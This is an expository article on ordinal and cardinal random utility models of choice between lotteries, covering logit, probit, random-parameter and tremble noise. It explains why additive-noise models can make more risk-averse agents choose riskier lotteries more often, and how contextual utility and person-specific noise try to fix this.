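# Ordinal and Cardinal Random Utility Models of Choice Between Lotteries: Monotonicity Against Continuity

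## How noisy choices between lotteries are modelled

Stochastic models of risky choice describe how likely a person is to pick each of several lotteries, where a lottery is a list of money payoffs with their probabilities. Theorists use the models to study which patterns of choice probabilities are coherent, and applied economists fit them to experimental and market data to estimate how strongly people dislike risk. Most of the models combine an ordinary theory of preference, usually expected utility, with a source of noise, and they fall into two classes. Cardinal models add the noise to a numerical difference between the lotteries, such as the difference in their expected utilities. Ordinal models use only rankings, and the main ones let preferences vary from one occasion to the next.

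In the standard cardinal models, a more risk-averse person can be more likely to choose the riskier lottery, which makes estimates of risk aversion hard to interpret. The main ordinal models avoid this problem, but their choice probabilities for extremely risk-averse people can jump when a payoff changes by a trivial amount. Researchers disagree about which defect is worse.

### Repeated choices

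Expected utility theory alone predicts that a person who faces the same two lotteries twice, in the same circumstances, will pick the same one both times unless the two are exactly equally good. But Mosteller and Nogee observed frequent switching in repeated trials as early as 1951, and switching rates of 15 to 30 per cent are common in later experiments. Changed circumstances may explain some of the switching when trials are days apart. However, *Stochastically more risk averse* (Wilcox 2007, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2011) cites four experiments in which subjects switched often between trials only minutes apart, with no change in their wealth or in the other risks they faced. *Stochastic Choice Theory* (Strzalecki 2025) likewise describes the share of reversals as substantial whether days or minutes separate the trials.

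Choice probabilities can describe a population or a single person, and the same formulas fit both cases. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) separates these two sources of randomness. Choices in data pooled over a population vary because people have different preferences. A single person may also choose differently on different occasions, by mistake or even because they like to randomise.

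Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, compared five noise models and found that, for predicting choices, the noise model can matter more than the theory of preference it is paired with.

### Lotteries, utility and risk aversion

Let the lottery X have payoffs x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Under expected utility a person has an increasing function u that converts money into utility, and values the lottery at

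EU(X) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

A good running example is the pair of lotteries in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, a 2015 working paper by Apesteguia and Ballester that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2018. The riskier lottery, X, pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1. The safer one, Y, pays $5 for sure. If u(x) = x, X is worth 0.9 + 6 = 6.9 and Y is worth 5, so a person who looks only at average payoffs chooses X.

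To describe people who dislike risk, economists mostly use two families of utility functions. The first has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), with parameter γ:

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ) if γ ≠ 1, and u(x) = log x if γ = 1.

The second has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with parameter α:

u(x) = −e^(−αx) / α if α ≠ 0, and u(x) = x if α = 0.

In both families, a person is risk neutral if the parameter is zero, risk averse if it is positive and risk seeking if it is negative. We write θ for the parameter when the family does not matter. If γ = 0.5, then u(x) = 2√x, so EU(X) = 1.80 + 1.55 = 3.35 and EU(Y) = 4.47, and the person prefers the sure $5. In the CRRA family, the preference switches from X to Y as γ rises past about 0.185.

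The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount a person finds exactly as good as the lottery, so CE(X) = u⁻¹(EU(X)). At γ = 0.5 it is (3.35/2)², or $2.80. It falls as γ rises, from $6.90 at γ = 0 to $1.51 at γ = 1 and $1.11 at γ = 2, and it approaches $1, the worst payoff, as γ grows without bound.

The names of the families reflect how certainty equivalents respond to changes in the payoffs. A CARA agent with α = 0.1 values X at $2.05, and adding $10 to both payoffs raises this value by exactly $10, to $12.05. The same change raises the value for the CRRA agent with γ = 0.5 by more than $10, from $2.80 to $14.60, because the risk matters less to someone who is richer whatever happens. Under CRRA, multiplying both payoffs by a positive number, such as ten, multiplies the certainty equivalent by the same number.

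The Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion measures the curvature of u at a given amount of money:

A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x).

The coefficient of absolute risk aversion, A(x), equals α at every x in the CARA family and γ/x in the CRRA family. For a CRRA agent with γ = 0.5, it is 0.1 at $5 and 0.01 at $50. Pratt proved in 1964 that if one agent's coefficient exceeds another's at every x, the first agent has the lower certainty equivalent for every risky lottery. Raising γ or α raises A(x) at every x, so Pratt's result justifies calling each a "risk-aversion parameter".

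Two further relations compare lotteries instead of agents. A mean-preserving spread makes a lottery riskier without changing its average. It replaces a payoff with a lottery whose expected value is that payoff, and this step can be repeated any number of times. Suppose a lottery gives equal chances of $4 and $10. Replacing the $10 with equal chances of $9 and $11 keeps the average at $7 but slightly lowers expected utility under u(x) = 2√x, from 5.162 to 5.158. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed in 1970 that every risk-averse expected-utility agent prefers the original lottery to the spread. In the running pair, neither lottery is a mean-preserving spread of the other, because X has a higher average than Y.

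One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every amount of money, it has at least as high a chance of paying that amount or more, and for some amount a higher chance. Raising the $1 prize in X to $2 gives a lottery that dominates X. Everyone who prefers more money to less prefers the dominating lottery, whatever their attitude to risk.

### Three noise models

The most common approach gives each lottery its own random error. The person picks X when EU(X) + ε(X) exceeds EU(Y) + ε(Y), where the two errors are independent draws from one distribution. Only the difference of the errors matters, so the choice probability is an increasing function F of the utility gap:

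P(X) = F(EU(X) − EU(Y)).

The distribution of the errors settles the shape of F. Errors from the type I extreme value distribution produce the logit model,

P(X) = e^(λEU(X)) / (e^(λEU(X)) + e^(λEU(Y))),

where λ is a precision parameter. At λ = 0 the choice is a coin toss. As λ grows, the lottery with the higher expected utility wins almost always. Normal errors produce the probit model. If each has standard deviation 1/λ, then P(X) = Φ(λ(EU(X) − EU(Y))/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. As Wilcox points out, one can read the error as noise in the person's own evaluation of the lotteries. The usual reading in econometrics is different: the agent knows the disturbance and the analyst does not.

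For the agent with γ = 0.5, EU(X) − EU(Y) is −1.12. In the logit model with λ = 1, this agent chooses X with probability 1/(1 + e^1.12), or about 25 per cent. In the probit model, the probability is 21 per cent.

The random parameter model, also known as the random preference model, leaves the evaluation of the lotteries undisturbed and shifts the agent's taste for risk instead. On each occasion the agent draws a shock ξ, adds it to θ, and then picks whichever lottery has the higher expected utility under the parameter θ + ξ. The calculation is easiest for a single-crossing pair, meaning two lotteries between which preference switches at most once, from the riskier to the safer, as risk aversion rises. Call the switching point θ₀. The agent picks X exactly when θ + ξ falls below θ₀, so P(X) = Ψ(θ₀ − θ), where Ψ is the distribution function of the shock. With logistic shocks,

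P(X) = e^(λθ₀) / (e^(λθ₀) + e^(λθ)).

The pair in the running example has its switching point at θ₀ = 0.185. If λ = 4, the shock has a standard deviation of about 0.45. The agent with γ = 0.5 then prefers X only when the shock is below −0.315, which happens 22 per cent of the time. If one lottery is better at every value of the parameter, there is no switching point, and the model assigns the better lottery a probability of one.

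The λ in the logit model is not comparable to the λ in the random parameter model, because the first multiplies units of utility and the second multiplies units of risk aversion. An analyst who fits both models to the same data set should expect quite different values of λ.

The third model is the tremble. The agent has one fixed preference and follows it, except that with a small constant probability τ the agent picks the other lottery. So P(X) is 1 − τ if the agent prefers X and τ if the agent prefers Y. With τ = 0.1, the agent with γ = 0.5 and an agent with γ = 5 both pick X 10 per cent of the time. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, observe that one can also write the tremble as an additive-noise model, by giving the best lottery a score of one and any other lottery a score of zero before adding the errors. Two equally good lotteries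 then both score one, and the agent picks each with probability one half.

| Chance of picking X ($1 or $60) over Y ($5) | γ = 0 | γ = 0.185 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit on expected utility, λ = 1 | 87% | 50% | 25% |
| Probit on expected utility, λ = 1 | 91% | 50% | 21% |
| Random parameter, λ = 4 | 68% | 50% | 22% |
| Tremble, τ = 0.1 | 90% | 50% | 10% |

Over this range the models look much alike, apart from the sudden step in the tremble model. They diverge at higher γ because, as Apesteguia and Ballester found, the chance of picking X in the logit model starts to rise again once γ passes about 0.75.

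### Gaps and rankings

A model is ordinal if its choice probabilities depend only on which lottery ranks higher under each preference the agent may have. The random parameter model is ordinal because P(X) depends only on which lottery ranks higher at each possible value of the parameter and how likely that value is, not on how much higher the lottery ranks. The tremble model is also ordinal, but it has a single preference instead of many. A model is cardinal if its choice probabilities depend on the size of a gap between the lotteries. The standard examples are logit and probit on expected utility.

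A gap in expected utility has no natural unit. Replacing u with a + b·u, for any constant a and any positive b, leaves every ranking of lotteries unchanged. The constant a cancels out of the gap, so it does no harm that Apesteguia and Ballester write the CARA function with an extra 1/α term that Keffert and Schweizer leave out. The factor b, however, rescales the gap. At γ = 0.5 the textbook CRRA function is 2√x, but √x represents the same preferences. Switching to √x halves the gap, from −1.12 to −0.56, and with λ still at 1 it raises the logit probability of X from 25 to 36 per cent. The switch does not change the probabilities in the random parameter model or the tremble.

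Measuring the payoffs in cents has a larger effect because it multiplies CRRA utility by 100^(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.5. The utility gap becomes −11.2, and the logit probability of X falls to about one in 75,000.

For one agent with a known γ, dividing λ by b restores the old probabilities. This fails when the same λ is used for people who differ in γ, because the right correction depends on γ. Changing from dollars to cents requires dividing λ by 100 at γ = 0, by 10 at γ = 0.5 and by 1 at γ = 1. More generally, Keffert and Schweizer note that multiplying the whole family by any positive function of θ changes no preferences. By choosing a formula for u, an analyst who keeps λ constant across people therefore makes a substantive assumption about how noisy the more risk-averse are compared with the less risk-averse. Wilcox makes the same point by treating such rescalings as hidden differences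 in precision between agents.

The difficulty remains if the choice probability depends on the ratio of the two expected utilities instead of their difference, as in Holt and Laury's much-used 2002 study. In the simplest version, P(X) = EU(X)/(EU(X) + EU(Y)), which is 43 per cent for the agent with γ = 0.5. The factor b cancels but the constant a does not, so adding 10 to the utility function raises the probability to 48 per cent.

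Not every cardinal model has this problem. The gap between certainty equivalents is measured in dollars, so rescaling u doesn't change it. At γ = 0.5 it is $5.00 − $2.80 = $2.20, whether u is 2√x or √x. The compensating premium, also in dollars, is the amount one must add to every payoff of the worse lottery to make it as good as the better one. For the same agent and lotteries it is $1.60, less than the gap because adding the same amount to every payoff of X raises utility most where X pays only $1. So cardinal models that use different dollar measures of how much better Y is assign different probabilities.

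### Random rankings in both classes

Ordinal models and additive-noise models both involve a random ranking of lotteries, although the term "random preference" can give the impression that only ordinal models do. An additive-noise model adds a random error to each lottery's expected utility and ranks the lotteries by the totals. The agent then picks the highest-ranked lottery. Some authors also call random parameter models "random utility models", which adds to the confusion.

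The two differ in the kind of ranking they produce. Expected utility implies the independence axiom, which says that if a person prefers Y to X, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not reverse the preference. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the person plays the chosen lottery or receives $1. X becomes X′, which pays $1 with probability 0.95 and $60 with probability 0.05. Y becomes Y′, which pays $5 or $1 with equal probability. An expected-utility agent who ranks Y above X must also rank Y′ above X′.

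In the logit model, all four lotteries have independent errors. For the agent with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the utility gap between X′ and Y′ is half the gap between X and Y, so the chance of picking X′ is 36 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for X. In about 27 per cent of draws the agent ranks Y above X but X′ above Y′, and in another 16 per cent the agent ranks X above Y but Y′ above X′. About 43 per cent of the random rankings therefore violate expected utility on these two pairs alone. Over all lotteries a violation is certain. Echenique and Tserenjigmid, following Strzalecki, state that with independent additive errors the realised utility has the expected-utility form with probability zero, because independent continuous errors almost surely fail to satisfy the axiom exactly. In a random parameter model, the realised utility has that form with probability one. For each draw of γ, the agent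 ranks X against Y in the same way as X′ against Y′, so the chance of picking the riskier lottery is the same in both pairs, at 22 per cent.

The random parameter model can also be written with additive errors, so addition is not in itself the problem. The error on each lottery is then its expected utility at θ + ξ minus its expected utility at θ, and adding these errors to expected utility at θ reproduces the model. The errors are not independent, because a single draw of ξ determines all of them. The noise enters the agent's preference before any lottery is evaluated, whereas the usual cardinal models add noise to each lottery separately after the agent has evaluated it.

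### Origins

The additive approach comes from psychology. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner founded the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations. He linked how easily people can tell two stimuli apart to the distance between the sensations they cause. L. L. Thurstone added random errors to such comparisons in 1927, and the ratio rule behind logit comes from R. Duncan Luce's work of 1959. Economists still use Fechner's name, as in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness* (Ryan, 2017), where choice probabilities have a Fechner representation if the chance of choosing one option over another never falls as the utility difference in its favour grows.

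In *Stochastic Models of Choice Behavior*, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1963) applied these ideas to economic decisions. They argued that a rank order of options fixes utility only on an ordinal scale, while many decision problems need a scale on which differences have meaning. For this reason, and because people's choices are often inconsistent, Becker and colleagues treated choice frequencies as the basic data and developed statistical tests of whether a given model fits them. Later writers cite the paper as a forerunner of both additive-noise and random-preference models.

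The three models became established in the study of risky choice in the mid-1990s. In 1994 Harless and Camerer fitted data with a constant error rate, called the tremble, while Hey and Orme used additive noise. Loomes and Sugden (1995), in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*, developed a third approach and showed that the same theory of preference can yield very different, sometimes surprising, hypotheses depending on how noise is modelled. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, summarises their central assumption that each individual has a set of preference orderings and makes each decision using one drawn at random from the set. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, found the axioms that characterise the expected-utility version.

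In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) ran an early test of the three models, using an experiment in which participants faced the decision problems twice. The tremble model generally performed poorly. The additive noise model predicted that participants would choose dominated lotteries more often than they did, and the random preference model could not account for the few such choices they made.

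## Proofs that a more risk-averse agent can choose the riskier lottery more often

In the logit model, the probability of choosing X ($1 or $60) over the sure $5 falls to a minimum of 22 per cent near γ = 0.75, the turning point that Apesteguia and Ballester found, and then rises towards 50 per cent as γ increases. An agent with γ = 5 values X at only $1.03, compared with $1.93 for an agent with γ = 0.75, yet chooses it twice as often.

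| γ | Certainty equivalent of X | EU(Y) − EU(X) | Chance of picking X (logit, λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.185 | $5.00 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 1.12 | 25% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 1.27 | 22% |
| 1 | $1.51 | 1.20 | 23% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 0.70 | 33% |
| 5 | $1.03 | 0.22 | 44% |
| 10 | $1.01 | 0.10 | 48% |

The certainty equivalents fall all the way down the table, so the problem lies in the utility gap, not in the preferences. For γ above 1, CRRA utility lies between −1/(γ − 1) and zero at every payoff of $1 or more. At γ = 10, $1 has a utility of −0.11, while $5 and $60 both have utilities less than a millionth below zero. The agent would give up nearly $4 to have Y instead of X, but the utility gap cannot exceed 0.11. Errors of the same size as before are now much larger than the gap. CARA utility has the same problem, because it lies between −1/α and zero for positive payoffs. With CARA, the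 chance of picking X falls to a minimum of 11 per cent at α = 0.11 and then rises.

The turning point doesn't depend on λ or on the choice between logit and probit. For any increasing F, the probability of choosing the other lottery is lowest where the gap in favour of Y is widest, so a larger λ lowers that minimum without changing where it occurs.

*Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) describes the same fall and rise for utility functions with hyperbolic absolute risk aversion (HARA), a family that includes CRRA and CARA. With more than two lotteries, all the choice probabilities converge on a common value as risk aversion grows, so an extremely risk-averse agent who faces four lotteries would pick each about a quarter of the time, however risky it is.

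### When a cardinal model is monotone

To find out how general the failure is, Apesteguia and Ballester used single-crossing pairs to define "riskier" for any family of utility functions. X counts as riskier than Y if preference can switch only from X to Y as θ rises. A sure amount forms such a pair with any lottery that has payoffs above and below it, because the lottery's certainty equivalent falls as θ rises. A lottery and its mean-preserving spread also form such a pair, with the switch at risk neutrality. So do the pairs in Holt and Laury's experiment, in which both lotteries have two payoffs with the same probabilities and the riskier one has the more extreme payoffs. Apesteguia and Ballester excluded pairs in which one lottery dominates the other, because all agents rank those the same way.

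A model is monotone for a single-crossing pair if the chance of picking the riskier lottery falls as θ rises. In a cardinal model with noise added to expected utility, that chance is F(D(θ)), where

D(θ) = EU_θ(X) − EU_θ(Y)

and F is the same for every agent. Since F is increasing, the model is monotone for the pair if and only if D falls as θ rises. Single crossing guarantees much less than this. It means that D is positive below the switching point θ₀ and negative above it, and leaves open how D moves once it is negative.

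If D is negative at some θ but tends to zero as θ grows without bound, it must rise at some higher θ, so the model is not monotone. With CRRA and CARA utilities, D tends to zero because the expected utility of every lottery does. Apesteguia and Ballester conclude that both families give a non-monotone model for every single-crossing pair without dominance, whatever the continuous distribution of the independent, identically distributed errors.

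They also proved that the chance of the riskier choice rises at every θ beyond some turning point, so the failure is not a temporary wobble. The proof differentiates the utility function with respect to the parameter. Let

v_θ(x) = −∂u_θ(x)/∂θ.

In both families v increases with money, so an agent could have v as its utility function. The slope of D is the expected value of v under Y minus its expected value under X, so the chance of picking X rises with θ exactly when that agent would prefer Y.

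This hypothetical agent is somewhat less risk averse than the real one. The coefficient of absolute risk aversion for v is α − 1/x in the CARA family and γ/x − 1/(x log x) in the CRRA family, compared with α and γ/x for the real agent. When the real agent is indifferent between X and a sure amount, the hypothetical agent still prefers X, so the turning point lies above θ₀. But as θ grows, the hypothetical agent's risk aversion also grows without bound, and it eventually prefers the safer lottery.

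The argument also explains why a better safe option makes the problem worse. The hypothetical agent switches to it at a lower level of risk aversion. Raising the sure amount in the running example from $5 to $10 lowers the turning point from 0.75 to about 0.18. Above that point, more risk aversion means more choices of X.

### The effect of larger payoffs

Larger payoffs bring the turning point closer to the point of indifference. Under CRRA, multiplying every payoff by t multiplies the utility gap by t^(1−γ). When t is above 1, this factor is smaller for agents with a higher γ, so the gap starts to shrink at a lower γ. With payoffs of $10 or $600 against $50, the turning point is about 0.42. It falls to 0.34 when the payoffs are a hundred times as large, or when the original payoffs are expressed in cents, and to 0.30 when they are a thousand times as large. Apesteguia and Ballester proved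 that it converges to the indifference point, here 0.185, as payoffs grow. In the limit, everyone who prefers the safer lottery is therefore in the problematic range.

Under CARA, adding a constant to every payoff has the same effect. Adding $10 lowers the turning point from 0.11 to about 0.056, and as the constant grows, the turning point again approaches the point of indifference, near 0.015. Apesteguia and Ballester also warn that multiplying the payoffs drives the CARA turning point to zero, but α is measured per dollar, so the point of indifference shrinks by the same factor.

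The payoffs in real experiments are large enough for this to matter. Apesteguia and Ballester calculated CRRA turning points for 36 pairs of lotteries from a 2008 experiment by Andersen and colleagues, with payoffs between 50 and 4,500. The turning points range from −1.7 to 2.3, and 27 of them are below 1. In one pair, the riskier lottery gives even chances of 3,850 or 100, and the safer one gives even chances of 2,000 or 1,600. Agents are indifferent between the two at γ = 0.15, and the probability of choosing the riskier lottery begins to rise with γ at 0.29.

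The CRRA theorem requires every payoff to be at least one unit of money. Apesteguia and Ballester adopt this condition for ease of exposition, but the result depends on it. When payoffs are measured in tens of dollars, for example, X pays 0.1 or 6 and Y pays 0.5. The utility gap then keeps widening as γ rises, so the logit model is monotone for this pair.

Changing the units only moves the problem to other lotteries. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, proved a result that holds in any units for two CRRA agents with parameters a > b choosing between any lottery and a mean-preserving spread of it. If all payoffs are multiplied by k, the ratio of the less risk-averse agent's utility gap to the more risk-averse agent's is proportional to k^(a−b), which grows without bound as k increases. So with equal noise, there is a single threshold for k above which the more risk-averse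 agent chooses the safer lottery less often than the other agent.

Consider a choice between a sure $10 and even chances of $4 and $16. The utility gap in favour of the sure amount is 0.27 for an agent with γ = 0.8 and 0.30 for an agent with γ = 0.3, so in the logit model with λ = 1 the more risk-averse agent chooses the riskier lottery more often. The order is reversed only if all the payoffs are scaled down to less than about 83 per cent of these amounts. Tripling the original payoffs widens the difference, so that the more risk-averse agent takes the sure amount 58 per cent of the time and the less risk-averse agent 66 per cent.

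### Why Pratt's ordering is not enough

Wilcox had come to the problem earlier, by asking what "more risk averse" should mean when choices are random. In Wilcox's definition, one agent is stochastically more risk averse than another if the first is more likely to choose the safer lottery in every pair related by a mean-preserving spread. When equal noise is added to expected utility, an agent who is more risk averse in Pratt's sense need not be stochastically more risk averse.

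The reason is that Pratt's theorem orders ratios of utility differences, while the model uses the differences themselves. One of Wilcox's examples, with lotteries from an experiment by Hey, makes this visible. The safer lottery pays £100 with probability 7/8 and £150 with probability 1/8. Its spread pays £50, £100 or £150 with probabilities 3/8, 1/8 and 4/8. Both average £106.25. With a little algebra, the utility gap in favour of the safer lottery becomes

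0.75 × [u(150) − u(50)] × (R − 0.5), where R = [u(100) − u(50)] / [u(150) − u(50)].

R is the fraction of the utility gain from £50 to £150 that the agent gets by reaching £100. By Pratt's theorem, R rises with risk aversion, from 0.53 at γ = 0.225 to 0.63 at γ = 1. But over the same interval the utility range u(150) − u(50) falls from 35.9 to 1.1. This fall outweighs the rise in R, so the difference in expected utility between the safer and riskier lotteries shrinks from 0.80 to 0.11. With λ = 1, the logit probability of choosing the safer lottery therefore drops from 69 to 53 per cent.

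Wilcox tried five ways of scaling CRRA utility to see whether a better formula for u would help. Two of them fix the utility distance between chosen payoffs at one for every agent, and these behaved well for a pair whose worst payoff was £0, the reference point in both scalings. All five failed badly on the pair with payoffs of £50, £100 and £150. Wilcox's remedy, contextual utility, divides the utility gap between the lotteries by the pair's utility range.

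Wilcox's examples use lotteries over three payoffs and logistic errors. Apesteguia and Ballester worried that analysts would dismiss these examples as special cases, and their own theorems cover any continuous error distribution and far more pairs of lotteries. On mean-preserving spreads, no reversal occurs between a risk-neutral agent and a risk-averse one. The risk-neutral agent is indifferent between a lottery and its spread and so picks each half the time, while the risk-averse agent picks the spread less than half the time. The reversals on these pairs arise between two risk-averse agents.

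### Comparisons with a sure amount

The textbook test of risk aversion is a choice between a lottery and a sure amount. *Stronger Utility* (Blavatskyy, 2011) defines one agent as probabilistically more risk averse than another if the first is at least as likely to choose the sure outcome over the lottery, for every sure outcome and every lottery, and more likely in at least one case. *Probabilistic risk aversion with an arbitrary outcome set* (Blavatskyy, 2011) shows that comparative risk aversion is well defined in the tremble model but not in the strong utility model, another name for the additive-noise model.

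With equal noise, the impossibility follows from applying the definition to lotteries that pay a single amount for certain. The more risk-averse agent must be at least as likely as the other to choose $5 over $10, and at least as likely to choose $10 over $5. Each agent's two probabilities add up to one, so both agents must choose $10 with the same probability. In the model, that probability is F(u(10) − u(5)), so the agents must have the same utility difference between $5 and $10, and likewise between any other two amounts. Their utility functions can then differ only by a constant, which makes the agents equally risk averse.

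Additive noise makes agents with different risk aversion behave very differently even when there is no risk. In the logit model with λ = 1, an agent with γ = 0.5 chooses a sure $5 over a sure $60 about once in 61,000 choices. An agent with γ = 2 does so 45 per cent of the time. Blavatskyy points to an axiom of the model that lets one replace a lottery with its certainty equivalent without changing any choice probability, so the agent's errors over sure amounts carry over to lotteries.

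*Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2014) requires the lottery to be risky, which excludes choices such as $5 against $10, where risk aversion is not at stake. Take any two expected-utility agents, with u₁ strictly more risk averse than u₂, and let w = u₁ − u₂. The first agent picks the lottery more often than the second exactly when the average of w over the lottery's payoffs exceeds w at the sure amount. Since u₁ is strictly more risk averse, w can't be the same at every payoff, so it is below its average at one of them. If the sure amount is close to that payoff, the more risk-averse agent picks the lottery more often. Such reversals therefore occur for every two such agents, not only in the CRRA and CARA families.

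For the agents with γ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the function is w(x) = −1/x − 2√x. Its average over the payoffs of X is almost equal to its value at $4, which is −4.25. Whenever the sure amount is above $4, the more risk-averse agent is more likely than the other to choose X. If the sure amount is $3, the more risk-averse agent is less likely to choose X, with a probability of 36 per cent compared with 47 per cent for the other.

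Adding the noise to certainty equivalents instead prevents this failure when one option is a sure amount. A sure $5 is worth $5 to everyone, and the certainty equivalent of the lottery falls as risk aversion rises, so the dollar gap always moves in favor of the sure $5. The failure can still occur when both lotteries are risky. Apesteguia and Ballester compare a lottery that pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $21 with probability 0.1 with one that gives even chances of $1 and $5. The first is a mean-preserving spread of the second. As α rises, both certainty equivalents approach the shared worst payoff of $1. The gap between them peaks at about $1.10 when α is near 0.24, then falls to $0.57 at α = 1 and $0.29 at α = 2. As the gap shrinks, the chance of choosing the riskier lottery rises.

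Apesteguia and Ballester point out that some cardinal models avoid these reversals. Adding noise to a mean-variance utility, the mean payoff minus θ times the variance, causes none in either kind of comparison. The utility of a sure amount doesn't depend on θ, and a spread has a higher variance at the same mean, so the safer option's utility minus the riskier option's rises linearly with θ. Equal noise produces reversals only when the utility scale makes this difference shrink as risk aversion rises.

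### Two problems for estimation

An analyst estimates γ from observed choices. If the probability of choosing X first falls and then rises as γ increases, the same probability can correspond to two values of γ. In the running example, agents with γ = 0.32 and γ = 2 both pick X 33 per cent of the time. The first agent values X at well over twice as much as the second, but an analyst could not distinguish them by observing repeated choices between X and the sure $5.

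The estimates also have a ceiling. Suppose the analyst fixes λ at 1 and someone picks X in 5 per cent of trials. No value of γ gives a probability of choosing X below 22 per cent, so the best fit is γ = 0.75, where that probability is lowest. Someone who never picks X gets the same estimate, even if that person cares only about the worst payoff. If λ can vary, the model can match the 5 per cent, but it can do so with any γ above 0.185 and a suitable λ, so the analyst learns only that the person prefers Y.

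The ceiling depends heavily on which lotteries the experimenter uses. In Apesteguia and Ballester's CARA examples, the lottery that pays $1 or $21 gives a ceiling of α = 0.32 when the alternative is a sure $2, and 0.15 when the alternative is the even chance of $1 or $5. Larger stakes lower the ceiling towards the point of indifference, which leaves less room to distinguish moderately from extremely risk-averse people.

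Data on several pairs reduce the first problem, because the turning points differ between pairs. If the sure amount is $3, the agent with γ = 0.32 picks X 64 per cent of the time and the agent with γ = 2 only 36 per cent. But an analyst who fits one γ and one λ to all the pairs still has to explain consistently safe choices with a model in which high risk aversion pushes the probabilities towards one half. Apesteguia and Ballester expected this to bias estimates of γ downwards, especially for the most risk-averse people, and their estimates from Danish data fit that pattern.

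## Whether different noise or different utility functions remove the reversals

The reversals described so far all arise when every agent has the same noise. An analyst who wants to keep a cardinal model can instead let the noise depend on the lotteries, the person, or both. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the noise simple and replace the CRRA and CARA utility functions.

### Dividing by the range of utilities

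Wilcox took the first route with contextual utility. If S is the safer lottery and R the riskier one, the model sets

P(S) = F( λ · [EU(S) − EU(R)] / [u(z_max) − u(z_min)] ),

where z_max and z_min are the highest and lowest payoffs in the pair. The idea comes from experiments on perception. In the 1950s, psychologists found that listeners confuse the same two tones more often when the other tones in the session cover a wider range. Wilcox assumes that errors in evaluating lotteries likewise grow in proportion to the range of utilities on offer.

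With three fixed payoffs z₁ < z₂ < z₃, a short calculation shows why the division works. Let S pay them with probabilities s₁, s₂, s₃ and R with probabilities r₁, r₂, r₃. The divided gap is

(s₂ − r₂)·v + (s₃ − r₃), where v = [u(z₂) − u(z₁)] / [u(z₃) − u(z₁)].

Only v depends on the utility function. By Pratt's theorem, v rises with risk aversion, and s₂ exceeds r₂ because the safer lottery gives a higher chance of the middle payoff. The chance of choosing S therefore rises with risk aversion. In the pair with payoffs of £50, £100 and £150, the divided gap grows from 0.022 at γ = 0.225 to 0.098 at γ = 1, while the undivided gap shrinks over the same range. The result also holds if the more risk-averse agent has the larger λ.

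Unlike ordinary logit, the model gives the same choice probabilities when every payoff is multiplied by ten under CRRA, because the gap and the range change by the same factor. The same holds under CARA when a constant is added to every payoff. Larger stakes therefore no longer push the turning point towards indifference, but they don't make people more consistent either, and Wilcox warns experimenters that scaling up payoffs may be a poor way to strengthen incentives.

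Apesteguia and Ballester showed that contextual utility stops being monotone once a pair of lotteries has more than three payoffs. Suppose the choice is between a sure $10 and a lottery that pays $1, $5 or $60 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. An agent with γ = 1.5 values the lottery at $4.51, and an agent with γ = 5 values it at $1.77. With logistic errors and λ = 10, the first agent takes the sure $10 in 85 per cent of trials, and the second, though more risk-averse, takes it in only 73 per cent.

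Dividing by the range fixes the utility of the worst payoff at zero and that of the best at one. As risk aversion rises, the utility of every payoff in between rises towards one. At γ = 1.5 the utility of the sure $10 is 0.79, while that of $5 is 0.63 and can rise further. Since the lottery pays $5 with probability 0.8, its value catches up with that of the sure $10. A pair with three payoffs has only one in the middle, so no other payoff's utility can catch up with it.

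This example is more damaging than a choice between two lotteries with the same worst payoff, where an extremely risk-averse agent hardly cares which one to take. Here one option is a sure amount, and the other is a riskier lottery whose worst payoff is lower than that amount.

### Noise estimated person by person

According to Keffert and Schweizer's summary, *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) argues that the failures of monotonicity are less worrying if the analyst estimates the size of the noise together with the risk-aversion parameter. A very risk-averse person has small utility gaps, and a low estimate of that person's noise can offset them. The worry is greatest when the analyst uses one noise parameter for a whole population whose members differ in risk aversion.

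Wilcox had examined a version of this remedy with data from an experiment by Hey in which 53 people each made 500 choices. Wilcox estimated λ and γ separately for each person and found that the logarithm of λ rose almost linearly with γ, with a slope of 4.24, so λ was roughly proportional to 69^γ. CRRA marginal utility is x^(−γ), and multiplying it by 69^γ gives (69/x)^γ, which equals one for everybody at a payoff of about £69.

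That was just enough for the lotteries in the experiment, which paid at most £150. Wilcox calculates that any slope above 4.09 removes the reversals from all 16 pairs in the design that consist of a lottery and its mean-preserving spread. But the reversals return if the same people choose between lotteries that pay £100, £150 or £200, because at each of these payoffs (69/x)^γ shrinks towards zero as γ rises, and the utility gaps shrink with it. A steeper slope only raises the payoffs at which this happens.

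Sung and Wincelberg show that a more flexible link between noise and risk aversion does not remove the reversals under CRRA or CARA utility. They introduce the result with two imaginary people, Anne with γ = 0.8 and Bob with γ = 0.3. Both follow a probit model, in which the noise in the utility gap has a variance of 0.5 for Anne and 1 for Bob. Anne is therefore both more risk averse and more precise. Anne and Bob each choose between a sure amount and an even chance of two payoffs, first at the original stakes and then with every payoff tripled.

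| Sure amount against even chances | Anne takes the sure amount | Bob takes the sure amount | Anne, payoffs tripled | Bob, payoffs tripled | Bob overtakes Anne when payoffs grow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 against $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 64% | 1.96 |
| $10 against $4 or $16 | 65% | 62% | 68% | 74% | 1.65 |
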